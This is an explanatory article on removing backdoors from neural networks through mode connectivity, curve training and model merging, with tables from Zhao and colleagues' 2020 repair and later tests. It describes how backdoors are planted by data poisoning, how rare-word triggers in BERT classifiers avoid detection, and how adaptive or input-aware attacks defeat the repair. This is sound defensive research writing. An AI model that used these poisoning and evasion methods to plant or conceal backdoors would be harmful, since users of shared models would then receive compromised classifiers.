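# Repairing Backdoored Models in Weight Space: Mode Connectivity and Model Merging

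## Backdoors, and models as points in weight space

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. Weight-space repair methods aim to remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They treat each complete setting of the weights as a point in a space and move the model to a better point. Some methods move it along a curve towards another model, some average it with other models, and some subtract an estimate of the change that the backdoor made. The first such repair dates from 2020 and drew on findings about the geometry of neural networks published in 2018.

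### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual example of a backdoor trigger for images is a small white square in the corner of the picture. A backdoored classifier of handwritten digits labels ordinary digits correctly, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the square is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built such classifiers using one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They poisoned the training data by copying a random share of the images, adding the bright pixels to the copies, and giving the copies the attacker's label. They then trained the network on the original images and the copies together. Because training fits a network to all of its examples, the network learned the rule about the corner along with the rules about digits.

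The researchers tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On images with a single bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. Their error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network. In a second case study, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office.

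With text, the trigger can be a rare word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used meaningless strings such as "cf" and "bb" to attack a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier gave one scathing review a 0.10% probability of being positive, and 100% after "cf" was inserted. The attackers chose rare strings because a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text and expose it, and because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a new task) would be more likely to overwrite a backdoor triggered by a common word. Other attacks use a sentence structure or a literary style as the trigger, which leaves no odd word for a reader to notice.

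Ordinary testing misses this because it measures accuracy on held-out examples, none of which carries the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in the ordinary digit images, so a tester could set off their backdoor only by guessing the trigger. In one variant, where the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one, the backdoored network even made slightly fewer errors on ordinary images than the clean one (0.48% against 0.50%).

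### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, and ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, computes ASR only on test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. This is sensible because, if the target is "positive", a model that labels a positive review positive is correct. A repair should lower ASR and preserve clean accuracy.

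A repair need not bring the ASR down to zero, because even a model that nobody has attacked makes mistakes, and some of them fall on the target label. Kurita and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.2% for a clean model on film reviews, against 100% for their backdoored ones. With two classes, every misclassified negative review is labelled "positive", which is the target. With ten classes, the mistakes spread over nine wrong labels, so a clean model's ASR is usually lower. For example, in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), image classifiers trained from scratch on small clean sets had ASRs between 0.3% and 5%, although many of them were poor classifiers.

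The floor can be far higher for subtle text triggers. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model on clean data and one on poisoned data for each attack, then gave both the same triggered test set. For film reviews and the language model BERT, they found:

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
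|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Poetic style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |

Shen and colleagues gave two reasons for the high scores of clean models. Rewriting a review as poetry can produce text so unlike the training data that any model misclassifies it; in a test with the poetic trigger, 21.1% of the rewritten reviews were such outliers. The rewriting can also change the review's meaning, making the attacker's label correct. They therefore proposed reporting the difference between the backdoored and clean models' rates, shown in the last column of the table. By that measure the poetic trigger is a weak backdoor, despite its 93% success rate. Likewise, a repair that leaves the poetic attack at about 80% has returned the model to the level of a clean one, and a repair that reduces it to zero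 has probably changed something else as well.

### The defender's position

The typical defender has downloaded a model from a public repository without its training data, so they cannot search that data for poisoned examples or retrain the model without them. They also do not know whether the model has a trigger or what it might be. They do have full access to the weights and a small set of trusted, correctly labelled examples, called the clean data. Zhao and colleagues used between 50 and 2,500 clean images.

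Some studies assume the defender has more information. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the case above from one in which someone has already identified the attack and the defender has some triggered examples. The second case is much easier, so good results there are only weak evidence that a method would work in the first.

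Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, though it is the obvious remedy. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and part of the backdoor survived. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started from a clean American detector.

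The defender can also use other people's models. Developers now start mostly from a few large pre-trained models (trained once on a great deal of general data) and publish fine-tuned versions of them. Model merging, which combines the weights of several models of the same architecture into one, has become routine. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that merged models make up about 30% of the entries on a public leaderboard of language models run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A model whose weights help to repair a backdoored one is called a donor model. Donors are easy to obtain, but the defender usually cannot vouch for them.

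### Weight space and the loss landscape

A network with a million weights is a list of a million numbers, and so a point in a million-dimensional space, called its weight space. For any fixed set of data, each point has a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. If loss is height, weight space becomes a landscape, and training is a walk downhill that ends near a low point, called a minimum or mode. Two training runs that start from different random weights end at different minima.

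The loss landscape depends on the data. A backdoored model and a clean model both have low loss on clean data, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. On triggered inputs with their correct labels, the clean model's loss is still low but the backdoored model's is high. The defender wants a point in weight space with low loss on both kinds of data, but without the trigger can measure only the loss on clean data.

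To ask whether two minima belong to the same valley, researchers walk in a straight line from one to the other and watch the loss. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained models with about the same loss, and let $L$ be the loss. The loss barrier, in the form Crisostomi gives it, is

$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

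At $\lambda = 0$ the expression in the first bracket is model A, at $\lambda = 1$ it is model B, and at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ it is their plain average. A barrier of zero means that the loss never rises above the average of the two end losses. Some authors subtract a weighted average of the end losses instead, as in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), which makes no difference when the two ends have equal loss. According to the same paper, barriers usually peak at the halfway point, which is the merged model that plain averaging produces.

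A network with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, so the settings $(2,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\ 2)$ both have zero loss. Their average, $(1.25,\ 1.25)$, multiplies the input by 1.5625 and has the highest loss on the straight line between them, so the barrier is about 0.32. The curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, which passes through $(1,\ 1)$, also connects the two settings, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

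Every path between the settings $(1,\ 1)$ and $(-1,\ -1)$, straight or curved, crosses a point where $w_1w_2 = 0$ and the loss is at least 1. Extra neurons can provide a way around this barrier. Suppose we add a second neuron with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that the network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2 + v_1v_2$. If $w_1 = w_2 = \cos t$ and $v_1 = v_2 = \sin t$, the total is $\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t = 1$ for every $t$. As $t$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, the first neuron's weights move from $(1,\ 1)$ to $(-1,\ -1)$ and the loss stays at zero, because $v_1v_2$ rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as $w_1w_2$ falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1.

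### Mode connectivity

Although real networks have many spare neurons, until 2018 researchers commonly pictured trained networks as lying in separate valleys of low loss, because the loss is high on a straight line between two of them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, error on a ten-class task reached 90%, no better than guessing. They then placed one point between the two networks and trained it to keep the loss low along the whole bent path through it. Accuracy was nearly constant along that path.

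Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently made the same discovery in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two minima and moved each network downhill in loss, perpendicular to the chain, until the highest loss along the chain stopped falling. Along the finished paths, training loss stayed essentially the same as at the ends, and test error rose slightly. They concluded that the minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. This finding is called mode connectivity.

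Garipov and colleagues found that networks along the path behave differently from one another. They combined the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network partway along. By about 40% of the way, the pair was already as accurate as the two ends combined, which could not happen if the two networks made the same mistakes. Moving along the path therefore changes what the network does while its accuracy holds, and a backdoor is one of the things that might change. Zhao and colleagues tested that idea in 2020. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found that many independently trained networks are joined by multi-dimensional regions of low loss, so a single curve is only one of many routes.

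### Straight lines, shared pre-training and task vectors

Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the straight line between two trained networks has low loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when it arises. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order, and measured the error along the line between the results. They counted the copies as connected if error rose by less than two percentage points. When they made the copies at the very start of training, only the smallest network met this standard, and for the others error on the line rose to the level of guessing. When they made the copies after 3% of training for a small network, or 20% for a large one, error stayed nearly flat along the line, so this much shared training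 was enough to lead both copies to the same low-loss region.

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share a very long stretch of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pairs of image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with pairs trained from random weights. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned pairs but clear barriers between the others, even when both models in a pair started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also closer together. On a task with ordinary photographs, the distance between them was 193, compared with 815 for the randomly initialized pair. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays (200 compared with 255).

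Part of the explanation is the order of the neurons. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the point in weight space but not the network's output. In the four-weight network above, one copy may use only the first neuron, $(1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$, and another only the second, $(0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1)$. Both return the input exactly, but their average, with every weight at one half, returns only half of it. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, and nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same one. Crisostomi describes algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match another's before averaging. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model seldom need this reordering, because pre-training has already fixed the order, and their plain average usually works. In 2024, researchers began to study whether averaging language models in this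 way preserves a backdoor present in one of them.

The last idea comes from subtraction. Abdelraheem and colleagues credit it to work by Ilharco and others in 2022. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pre-trained model and $\theta_k$ the same model after fine-tuning on task $k$, the task vector is

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

the change that fine-tuning made to every weight. Adding $\alpha\tau_k$ to the pre-trained weights, with $\alpha$ a number the user picks, gives the model more or less of the task, and a negative $\alpha$ takes the behaviour away. Crisostomi's example is a model fine-tuned on toxic text: subtracting its task vector from the base model makes the base model less toxic.

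Averaging looks simple in these terms. The mean of $n$ models fine-tuned from one base is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\theta_k = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k.$$

If one of four models has a backdoor that the others lack, averaging their weights keeps a quarter of the weight change that planted it. But a network's behaviour does not scale in proportion to its weights, so the formula alone does not show whether a quarter is enough for the backdoor to work.

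## 2020: repairing a backdoored network along a trained low-loss curve

Zhao and colleagues at Northeastern University and IBM Research presented the first repair of this kind at ICLR 2020. They considered a user who has a small set of clean images and two networks of the same architecture from untrusted sources, either of which may contain a backdoor. The user joins the two networks with a curve in weight space, trains the curve on the clean images so that loss stays low along it, and takes one network from the curve. In their experiments, the backdoor worked nearly every time in the two original networks and almost never in most of the networks between them. Later papers call the method mode connectivity repair (MCR).

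Co-author Pin-Yu Chen told TechTalks for *Adversarial AI* (2020) that the team assumed only that the model might have been tampered with, and that it had nicknamed the method "model sanitizer".

### The curve and how to train it

Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two networks. The curve needs a third full set of weights, $\theta$, called the bend. Zhao and colleagues used a quadratic Bezier curve, which mixes the three sets in proportions that depend on a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

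$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2 .$$

The curve starts at the first network, $w_1$, when $t=0$ and ends at the second, $w_2$, when $t=1$. It leaves $w_1$ in the direction of the bend, $\theta$, then turns towards $w_2$ without passing through $\theta$. The proportions of $w_1$, $\theta$ and $w_2$ always add up to 1, and at the halfway point they are a quarter, a half and a quarter.

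Garipov and colleagues, whose 2018 method the team adopted, also used a simpler shape, the polygonal chain. It consists of two straight segments that meet at the bend:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\big(t\,\theta + (0.5-t)\,w_1\big), & 0 \le t \le 0.5,\\[2pt] 2\big((t-0.5)\,w_2 + (1-t)\,\theta\big), & 0.5 \le t \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Here the halfway point is the bend. Both shapes have the same number of trainable values, one for every weight in the network.

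Training changes only $\theta$, while the two endpoints stay fixed. The aim is a low average loss over all the networks on the curve:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\big[\,\ell(\phi_\theta(t))\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $U(0,1)$ means that every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Strictly, an average over the curve should give equal weight to equal lengths of curve, and equal steps in $t$ do not cover equal lengths. Garipov and colleagues could not compute the gradient of the exact version for Bezier curves, and found that the two averages came out very close anyway.

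In practice the training runs like this:

1. Place $\theta$ halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$.
2. Draw a random $t$ and compute the weights $\phi_\theta(t)$.
3. Run a batch of clean images through the network with those weights, and compute the loss and its gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by $2t(1-t)$, the share of $\theta$ in the mixture, and use the result to update $\theta$.
5. Repeat. Zhao and colleagues made 100 passes over the clean images.

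Each pass over the data takes more computation than in ordinary training, usually less than 50% more by Garipov and colleagues' measurements. The repair uses at most a few thousand images, so the total computation is small. Networks that use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output by its average and spread, need one extra pass over the data at the end to compute those statistics for the chosen point on the curve.

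The two-weight network from the discussion of loss barriers, with endpoints $(2,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\ 2)$, shows what the bend does. With the bend at $(0.75,\ 0.75)$, the halfway point of the Bezier curve is exactly $(1,\ 1)$, which has zero loss. At $t = 0.1$ the curve gives $(1.76,\ 0.56)$, whose product is 0.986, so the loss is about 0.0002. The straight line at the same $t$ gives $(1.85,\ 0.65)$ and a loss of 0.04. The bend itself has a loss of 0.19, but it only has to pull the curve toward low-loss weights.

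The curve is trained only on clean, correctly labeled images, so the loss does not measure how the network responds to the trigger.

### Taking one network from the curve

The last step is to pick a value of $t$. At $t = 0.1$, one of the points that Zhao and colleagues used, the repaired weights are

$$\phi_\theta(0.1) = 0.81\,w_1 + 0.18\,\theta + 0.01\,w_2 .$$

At $t = 0.2$, the repaired network is 0.64 of the first backdoored network, 0.32 of the bend and 0.04 of the second backdoored network. Because the bend starts at the midpoint between the two, about four fifths of the repaired network comes from the first. The second contributes almost nothing directly, and its influence comes through the bend.

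The defender can measure clean accuracy at each point on the curve but not ASR. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects in Machine Learning Systems*, a patent application by four members of the team, Chen, Das and colleagues (2021) therefore choose the point furthest from the first model that still meets a set accuracy. How well this rule works depends on how clean accuracy and ASR change along the curve.

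### The experiments

The team used two sets of small images, each with ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They trained a 16-layer VGG network and a 26-layer ResNet on each. Following Gu and colleagues, they put a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images. The single-target attack relabeled all of these images as "class 1", and the all-targets attack relabeled each one as the next class in the list.

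The networks at both ends of a curve were trained on the same poisoned dataset. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the single-target attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on one endpoint and 98% on the other. Their errors on clean images were 15% and 13%, close to the 12% of an untampered network. The all-targets attack succeeded about 87% of the time. It is harder to learn because the target label depends on the image.

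The clean data came from the original test sets, in amounts of 2,500, 1,000, 500, 250 and 50 images. The team measured accuracy and ASR on 5,000 other test images.

They compared the curve with four other remedies that a defender might try:

- **Fine-tuning:** 100 further passes of training on the clean images, starting from a backdoored network.
- **Pruning:** removing the filters (small pattern detectors in the network) that matter least to the output, about 60% of the weights for VGG and 20% for ResNet, and then retraining on the clean images.
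- **Training from scratch:** a new network trained on the clean images alone.
- **Random noise:** adding a random number to every weight, with a typical size equal to the difference between the two endpoints.

The table lists clean accuracy, then ASR, for the single-target attack when the defender has 250 clean images. Adding noise uses no images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG | CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN, ResNet | SVHN, VGG |
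|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 77% / 3.3% | 77% / 2.3% | 89% / 4.3% | 87% / 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 74% / 1.9% | 83% / 20% | 89% / 63% | 89% / 30% |
| Pruning | 82% / 79% | 79% / 86% | 91% / 92% | 89% / 86% |
| From scratch | 30% / 3.2% | 29% / 8.2% | 34% / 2.2% | 54% / 4.7% |
| Random noise | 21% / 97% | 12% / 95% | 13% / 51% | 22% / 79% |

Training from scratch avoids the backdoor, but 250 images are too few to train a useful network. Pruning preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor almost intact. Noise of this size ruins the network and often leaves the backdoor working. The useful comparison is therefore between the curve and fine-tuning.

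### How much better than fine-tuning?

The largest gain is on SVHN with a ResNet. With 250 clean images, the curve and fine-tuning both keep 89% clean accuracy, but ASR is 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% with the curve. Results with other amounts of clean data are more mixed. Each cell again shows clean accuracy and then ASR.

| Network | Method | 2,500 images | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
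| CIFAR-10, VGG | Curve | 88% / 1.1% | 80% / 1.5% | 63% / 2.5% |
| | Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 78% / 0.5% | 46% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Curve | 87% / 0.6% | 80% / 1.3% | 67% / 5.3% |
| | Fine-tuning | 85% / 0.7% | 83% / 19% | 72% / 18% |
| SVHN, ResNet | Curve | 96% / 2.5% | 93% / 3.6% | 82% / 16% |
| | Fine-tuning | 96% / 14% | 91% / 29% | 76% / 60% |
| SVHN, VGG | Curve | 95% / 2% | 91% / 2% | 75% / 22% |
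| | Fine-tuning | 93% / 11% | 90% / 13% | 77% / 61% |

On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, fine-tuning removes the backdoor as well as the curve does, and slightly better with 500 images. The curve gives higher accuracy, but the gap is large only when clean data is very scarce (63% against 46% with 50 images). With a ResNet on the same images, fine-tuning is more accurate at every clean-set size except 2,500. With 500 images or fewer, however, it removes the backdoor less well than the curve, leaving an attack success rate of 18% to 20%.

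Across the four networks and five amounts of clean data, the curve had the lower ASR in 18 of 20 comparisons. Its clean accuracy was higher in 11, equal in three and lower in six. These results are too mixed to support the claim by Zhao and colleagues that their method consistently kept superior clean accuracy. The evidence for a lower ASR is much stronger, especially on SVHN.

The curve does not always lower a network's attack success rate (ASR) to that of a clean network. With 50 images, the repaired SVHN networks had ASRs of 16% and 22%, while random guessing among the ten classes would pick the attacker's class about 10% of the time.

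The fine-tuning results also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the team varied it for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a high rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor quickly but reduced accuracy more, while a low rate of 0.01 kept accuracy high but removed the backdoor slowly. With 1,000 clean images, the low rate gave better clean accuracy than the curve but left an ASR of about 40%. The team argued that this makes fine-tuning risky, because a defender who cannot see the ASR has no way to find the right rate. That is a fair point in the curve's favour, but the defender also has to choose $t$ without seeing the ASR, and the values of $t$ in the tables differ from one network to another (0.1 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for both ResNets and 0.7 for VGG on SVHN).

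Training settings may also explain why pruning did so much worse than fine-tuning. Both methods trained the network on clean images for 100 passes, which pruning did after removing filters. Yet with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the pruned VGG network kept an ASR of 43%, compared with 1.5% for the fine-tuned one. It would be surprising if removing filters protected a backdoor that much, so the two rounds of training probably differed in some way.

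### What happens along the curve

For one of the four networks, the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the team trained ten curves for each amount of clean data, with different starting points and learning rates. The averages show how ASR and accuracy change with $t$:

| | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.4$ | $t = 0.6$ | $t = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, 2,500 images | 87% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| ASR, 2,500 images | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
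| Clean accuracy, 50 images | 69% | 40.5% | 36.9% | 64% |
| ASR, 50 images | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

ASR reaches its lowest level by $t = 0.2$. Going further into the curve greatly reduces accuracy, particularly with 50 images, without lowering ASR any more. In the VGG experiments, most networks from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.9$ resisted the attack.

The drop in accuracy near the middle of the curve has little to do with the backdoor. When the team connected two untampered VGG networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by up to 5 points with a curve trained on 2,500 images and up to 10 with one trained on 1,000, and the worst networks again lay near the middle. Garipov and colleagues had found nearly constant accuracy because they trained their curves on the full training set. A defender with only a few images gets a curve whose networks fit those images but are less accurate on others.

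Results varied little between the ten curves. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was below 0.4 points at every $t$ in the table. Garipov and colleagues had shown that different curves can connect the same endpoints. For one pair of VGG networks 50 units apart, two training runs produced bends 29.6 units apart. The repair evidently does not depend on finding one particular curve. The ten runs varied only the curve training, so they do not show how much the result would vary with a different pair of backdoored endpoints.

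A repaired network could have a low ASR and still give triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared its predictions with the true labels. Away from the ends of the curve, the error on triggered images followed the ordinary test error, so the repaired networks mostly classified triggered images correctly. The team reported the same general pattern on CIFAR-100.

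The curve also worked against a different attack, which edits the weights directly so that the network mislabels four chosen images. At $t = 0.1$, none of the four errors remained for any network or amount of clean data tested. Fine-tuning removed all four in most cases and left one in the others.

### One model instead of two

Many defenders don't have two untrusted networks of the same architecture. For a defender with only one backdoored network, Zhao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning it on the clean data to make the second endpoint, then training a curve between the two versions.

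They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, which they fine-tuned on 2,000 images for 100 passes. The trigger no longer had any effect on the fine-tuned network. They then trained curves with different amounts of clean data. With 250 images, ASR fell to zero by $t = 0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than the fine-tuned network's at $t = 1$.

The defender in this experiment could use the network at the far end of the curve, which is already clean and more accurate. The curve would be useful if fine-tuning left the backdoor in place, as it did on SVHN, or if it removed the backdoor but lost so much accuracy that a point nearer the original network would be better. The experiment tests neither case, because it uses the only one of the four networks on which fine-tuning alone worked well.

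In their patent application, Chen and colleagues write that light fine-tuning generally does not eliminate the backdoor, and that the curve produces safe models even when both ends are backdoored. The second claim is well supported when the ends are separately trained networks. But a network and its fine-tuned copy probably lie close together in the same low-loss region, as fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network do, so a curve between them may stay in the area where the backdoor works.

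The same problem arises when an attacker publishes two nearly identical models. Zhao and colleagues advise treating them as one model, which means fine-tuning first, so the outcome again depends largely on how well fine-tuning works.

The team also connected a network trained on a set with 30% poisoned images to one trained on a set with 10%. The curve between them removed the backdoor about as quickly as before. The paper describes no test with a different trigger in each network, though a defender who downloads models from two unconnected strangers would be more likely to face that case.

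### Why does the backdoor disappear?

In the first of two analyses meant to explain their result, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the repair could be luck. They made 1,000 copies of a backdoored network and added random noise to each, scaling the noise for each weight to the difference between the two endpoints. The copies had low clean accuracy and high ASR. They concluded that a good network is unlikely to turn up by chance and that following the curve is necessary.

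The test rules out one poor alternative but is less informative than it looks, because the noisy copies are much further from the starting network than the repaired one is. Noise of that size moves a network about as far as the whole gap between the endpoints. If the bend were still at the midpoint, where it started, the network at $t = 0.1$ would have moved only a tenth of the gap ($0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.10$). Training pushes the bend off the straight line, so the true distance is somewhat greater, but probably still a fraction of the distance the noise covers. A fairer control would use noise of the same length as the step along the curve, followed by the same training on clean images. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the curve from that of moving a moderate distance and training on clean data.

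The second analysis looks at input gradients. The input gradient of a network is a list with one number for each pixel, showing how the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. For each image the team compared the gradient in a network on the curve with the gradient in the endpoint network, using

$$m = \frac{|s-1|}{2},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. So $m$ is 0 for identical directions and 1 for opposite ones. Gradients for clean images stayed closer to those of the endpoints than gradients for triggered images did. The researchers read this as the reason why the repaired networks behave like the endpoints on clean images and unlike them on triggered ones.

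Their reasoning relies on an approximation. Near an image $x_i$, the loss of the network at $t$ is roughly

$$\ell(x \mid w_t) \approx \ell(x_i \mid w_t) + \nabla_x \ell(x_i \mid w_t)^{\top}(x - x_i),$$

and they assume that the first term is the same for every $t$, because the loss along the curve is flat. The loss is flat for clean images, but for triggered images it cannot be, since the network's answer changes from the attacker's label to the correct one within the first tenth of the curve. The assumption therefore fails for exactly the images that need explaining. What is left is a second measurement of a known fact, that the networks along the curve treat triggered images differently from the endpoints.

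Neither analysis explains why training on clean images should remove the backdoor, and a small example shows that it need not. Give the two-weight network one more weight, $b$, which multiplies a signal that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in every clean image. The output is $w_1w_2$ times the input, plus $b$ times the trigger signal. Suppose both endpoints have $b = 1$. On clean images $b$ doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero and it stays at its starting value of 1 at the bend. Every network on the curve then has $b = 1$ and a fully working backdoor. (A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, would slowly shrink $b$.) The method can therefore succeed only if real networks store the backdoor at least partly in weights that clean images also use, so that adjusting those weights for clean images disturbs it. The experiments suggest that this was true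 for white blocks in the corner of a picture, but they do not show that it holds for every backdoor.

Another experiment in the same paper showed that loss along a path can stay flat for one kind of input and peak for another. The team connected an ordinary network to one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Loss on ordinary images showed no barrier along the path, but loss on adversarial examples rose to a clear peak between the two ends. Similarly, loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels is low at two backdoored networks and higher in the repaired region between them. Work from 2023 and 2024 mapped in more detail where backdoored and clean solutions lie.

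### An attacker who expects the repair

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the defender will train a curve. The attacker cannot tamper with the defender's clean images but can use the same training procedure. The attacker trains two backdoored networks on one poisoned data set, then joins them with a curve trained on the same data, adjusting the two endpoints as well as the bend. The attacker then publishes only the endpoints, hoping that a defender who connects them will land on the poisoned curve.

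The attacker's part worked. On 10,000 test images the ASR was above 95% along the attacker's entire curve, for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and the single-target attack. This matters for the question of why the repair works, because it means that two backdoored networks can be joined by a path on which every network has the backdoor. Mode connectivity alone therefore does not remove a backdoor, and what the curve learns from its training images must do much of the work. (The endpoints also moved in this experiment, so it does not prove that such a path exists between any given pair.)

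The defender then trained a new curve between the published endpoints on clean images, and most networks on it were safe again. The safe stretch was narrower, from about $t = 0.25$ to $t = 0.75$, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for the ordinary attack. A defender who had settled on $t = 0.1$ from the earlier experiments might have picked a network that still had the backdoor. At $t = 0.27$, the point the team reported, the results were as follows, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

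| Method | 2,500 images | 1,000 images | 500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve ($t = 0.27$) | 90% / 3.8% | 87% / 2.9% | 83% / 3.6% | 81% / 4.2% | 75% / 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 88% / 4.1% | 84% / 4.6% | 82% / 4.4% | 80% / 3.9% | 69% / 5.9% |
| Pruning | 87% / 29% | 85% / 48% | 83% / 69% | 81% / 77% | 79% / 81% |

Fine-tuning removes the backdoor almost as well as the curve does. Its ASR is within 1.7 points of the curve's for every number of clean images, and slightly lower with 250. The curve's clean accuracy is one to three points higher, except with 50 images, where it is six points higher. The attack was designed to defeat the curve, and it narrowed the curve's safe stretch without making plain fine-tuning much worse. The experiment also used the pairing of dataset and network on which fine-tuning had always done well. A test on SVHN, where the curve had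 its clear advantage, would have been better evidence of whether that advantage survives an informed attacker.

The attack is also fairly mild. The attacker poisons one curve and hopes that the defender's curve will resemble it. A stronger attacker could also simulate the defender's training on clean images and try to make the backdoor survive it before publishing the models. Even without such measures, the defense can fail on other tasks. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) ran the team's published code at $t = 0.5$ on a network that follows objects through video, and the backdoor remained.

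## 2020 to 2024: how the curve method fared in other researchers' tests

Between 2020 and 2023, at least six papers by other researchers tested the curve repair. Three presented a new kind of backdoor and three presented a rival repair, so all six groups had a reason to want the curve to do poorly. Their numbers are still useful because four of the groups ran the code Zhao and colleagues published, and together they tried many triggers that are harder to remove than a white block in the corner of a picture.

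### Triggers that the curve did not remove

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, built a backdoor whose trigger varies with the image. They trained the classifier together with a generator network, which takes an image as input and produces a pattern for that image alone. On about 10% of the training images, they added the image's own pattern and changed the label to the attacker's target. On another 10%, they added a pattern made for a different image and kept the correct label. They also penalized the generator for producing similar patterns for different images. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier, an 18-layer ResNet, had 94.65% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.32%. It still correctly labelled 88.16% of images that carried another image's pattern.

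They then trained curves on small clean sets and plotted the error on clean images along them, together with the share of triggered images that did not get the attacker's label. A good repair keeps the first low and pushes the second towards 100%. Here the largest gap between the two was 20 points, at $t = 0.5$ with 2,500 clean images. A network on the curve with a clean error of 15% would therefore still have had an ASR of at least 65%. In the original experiments, also with a ResNet and 2,500 images, the gap was about 86 points.

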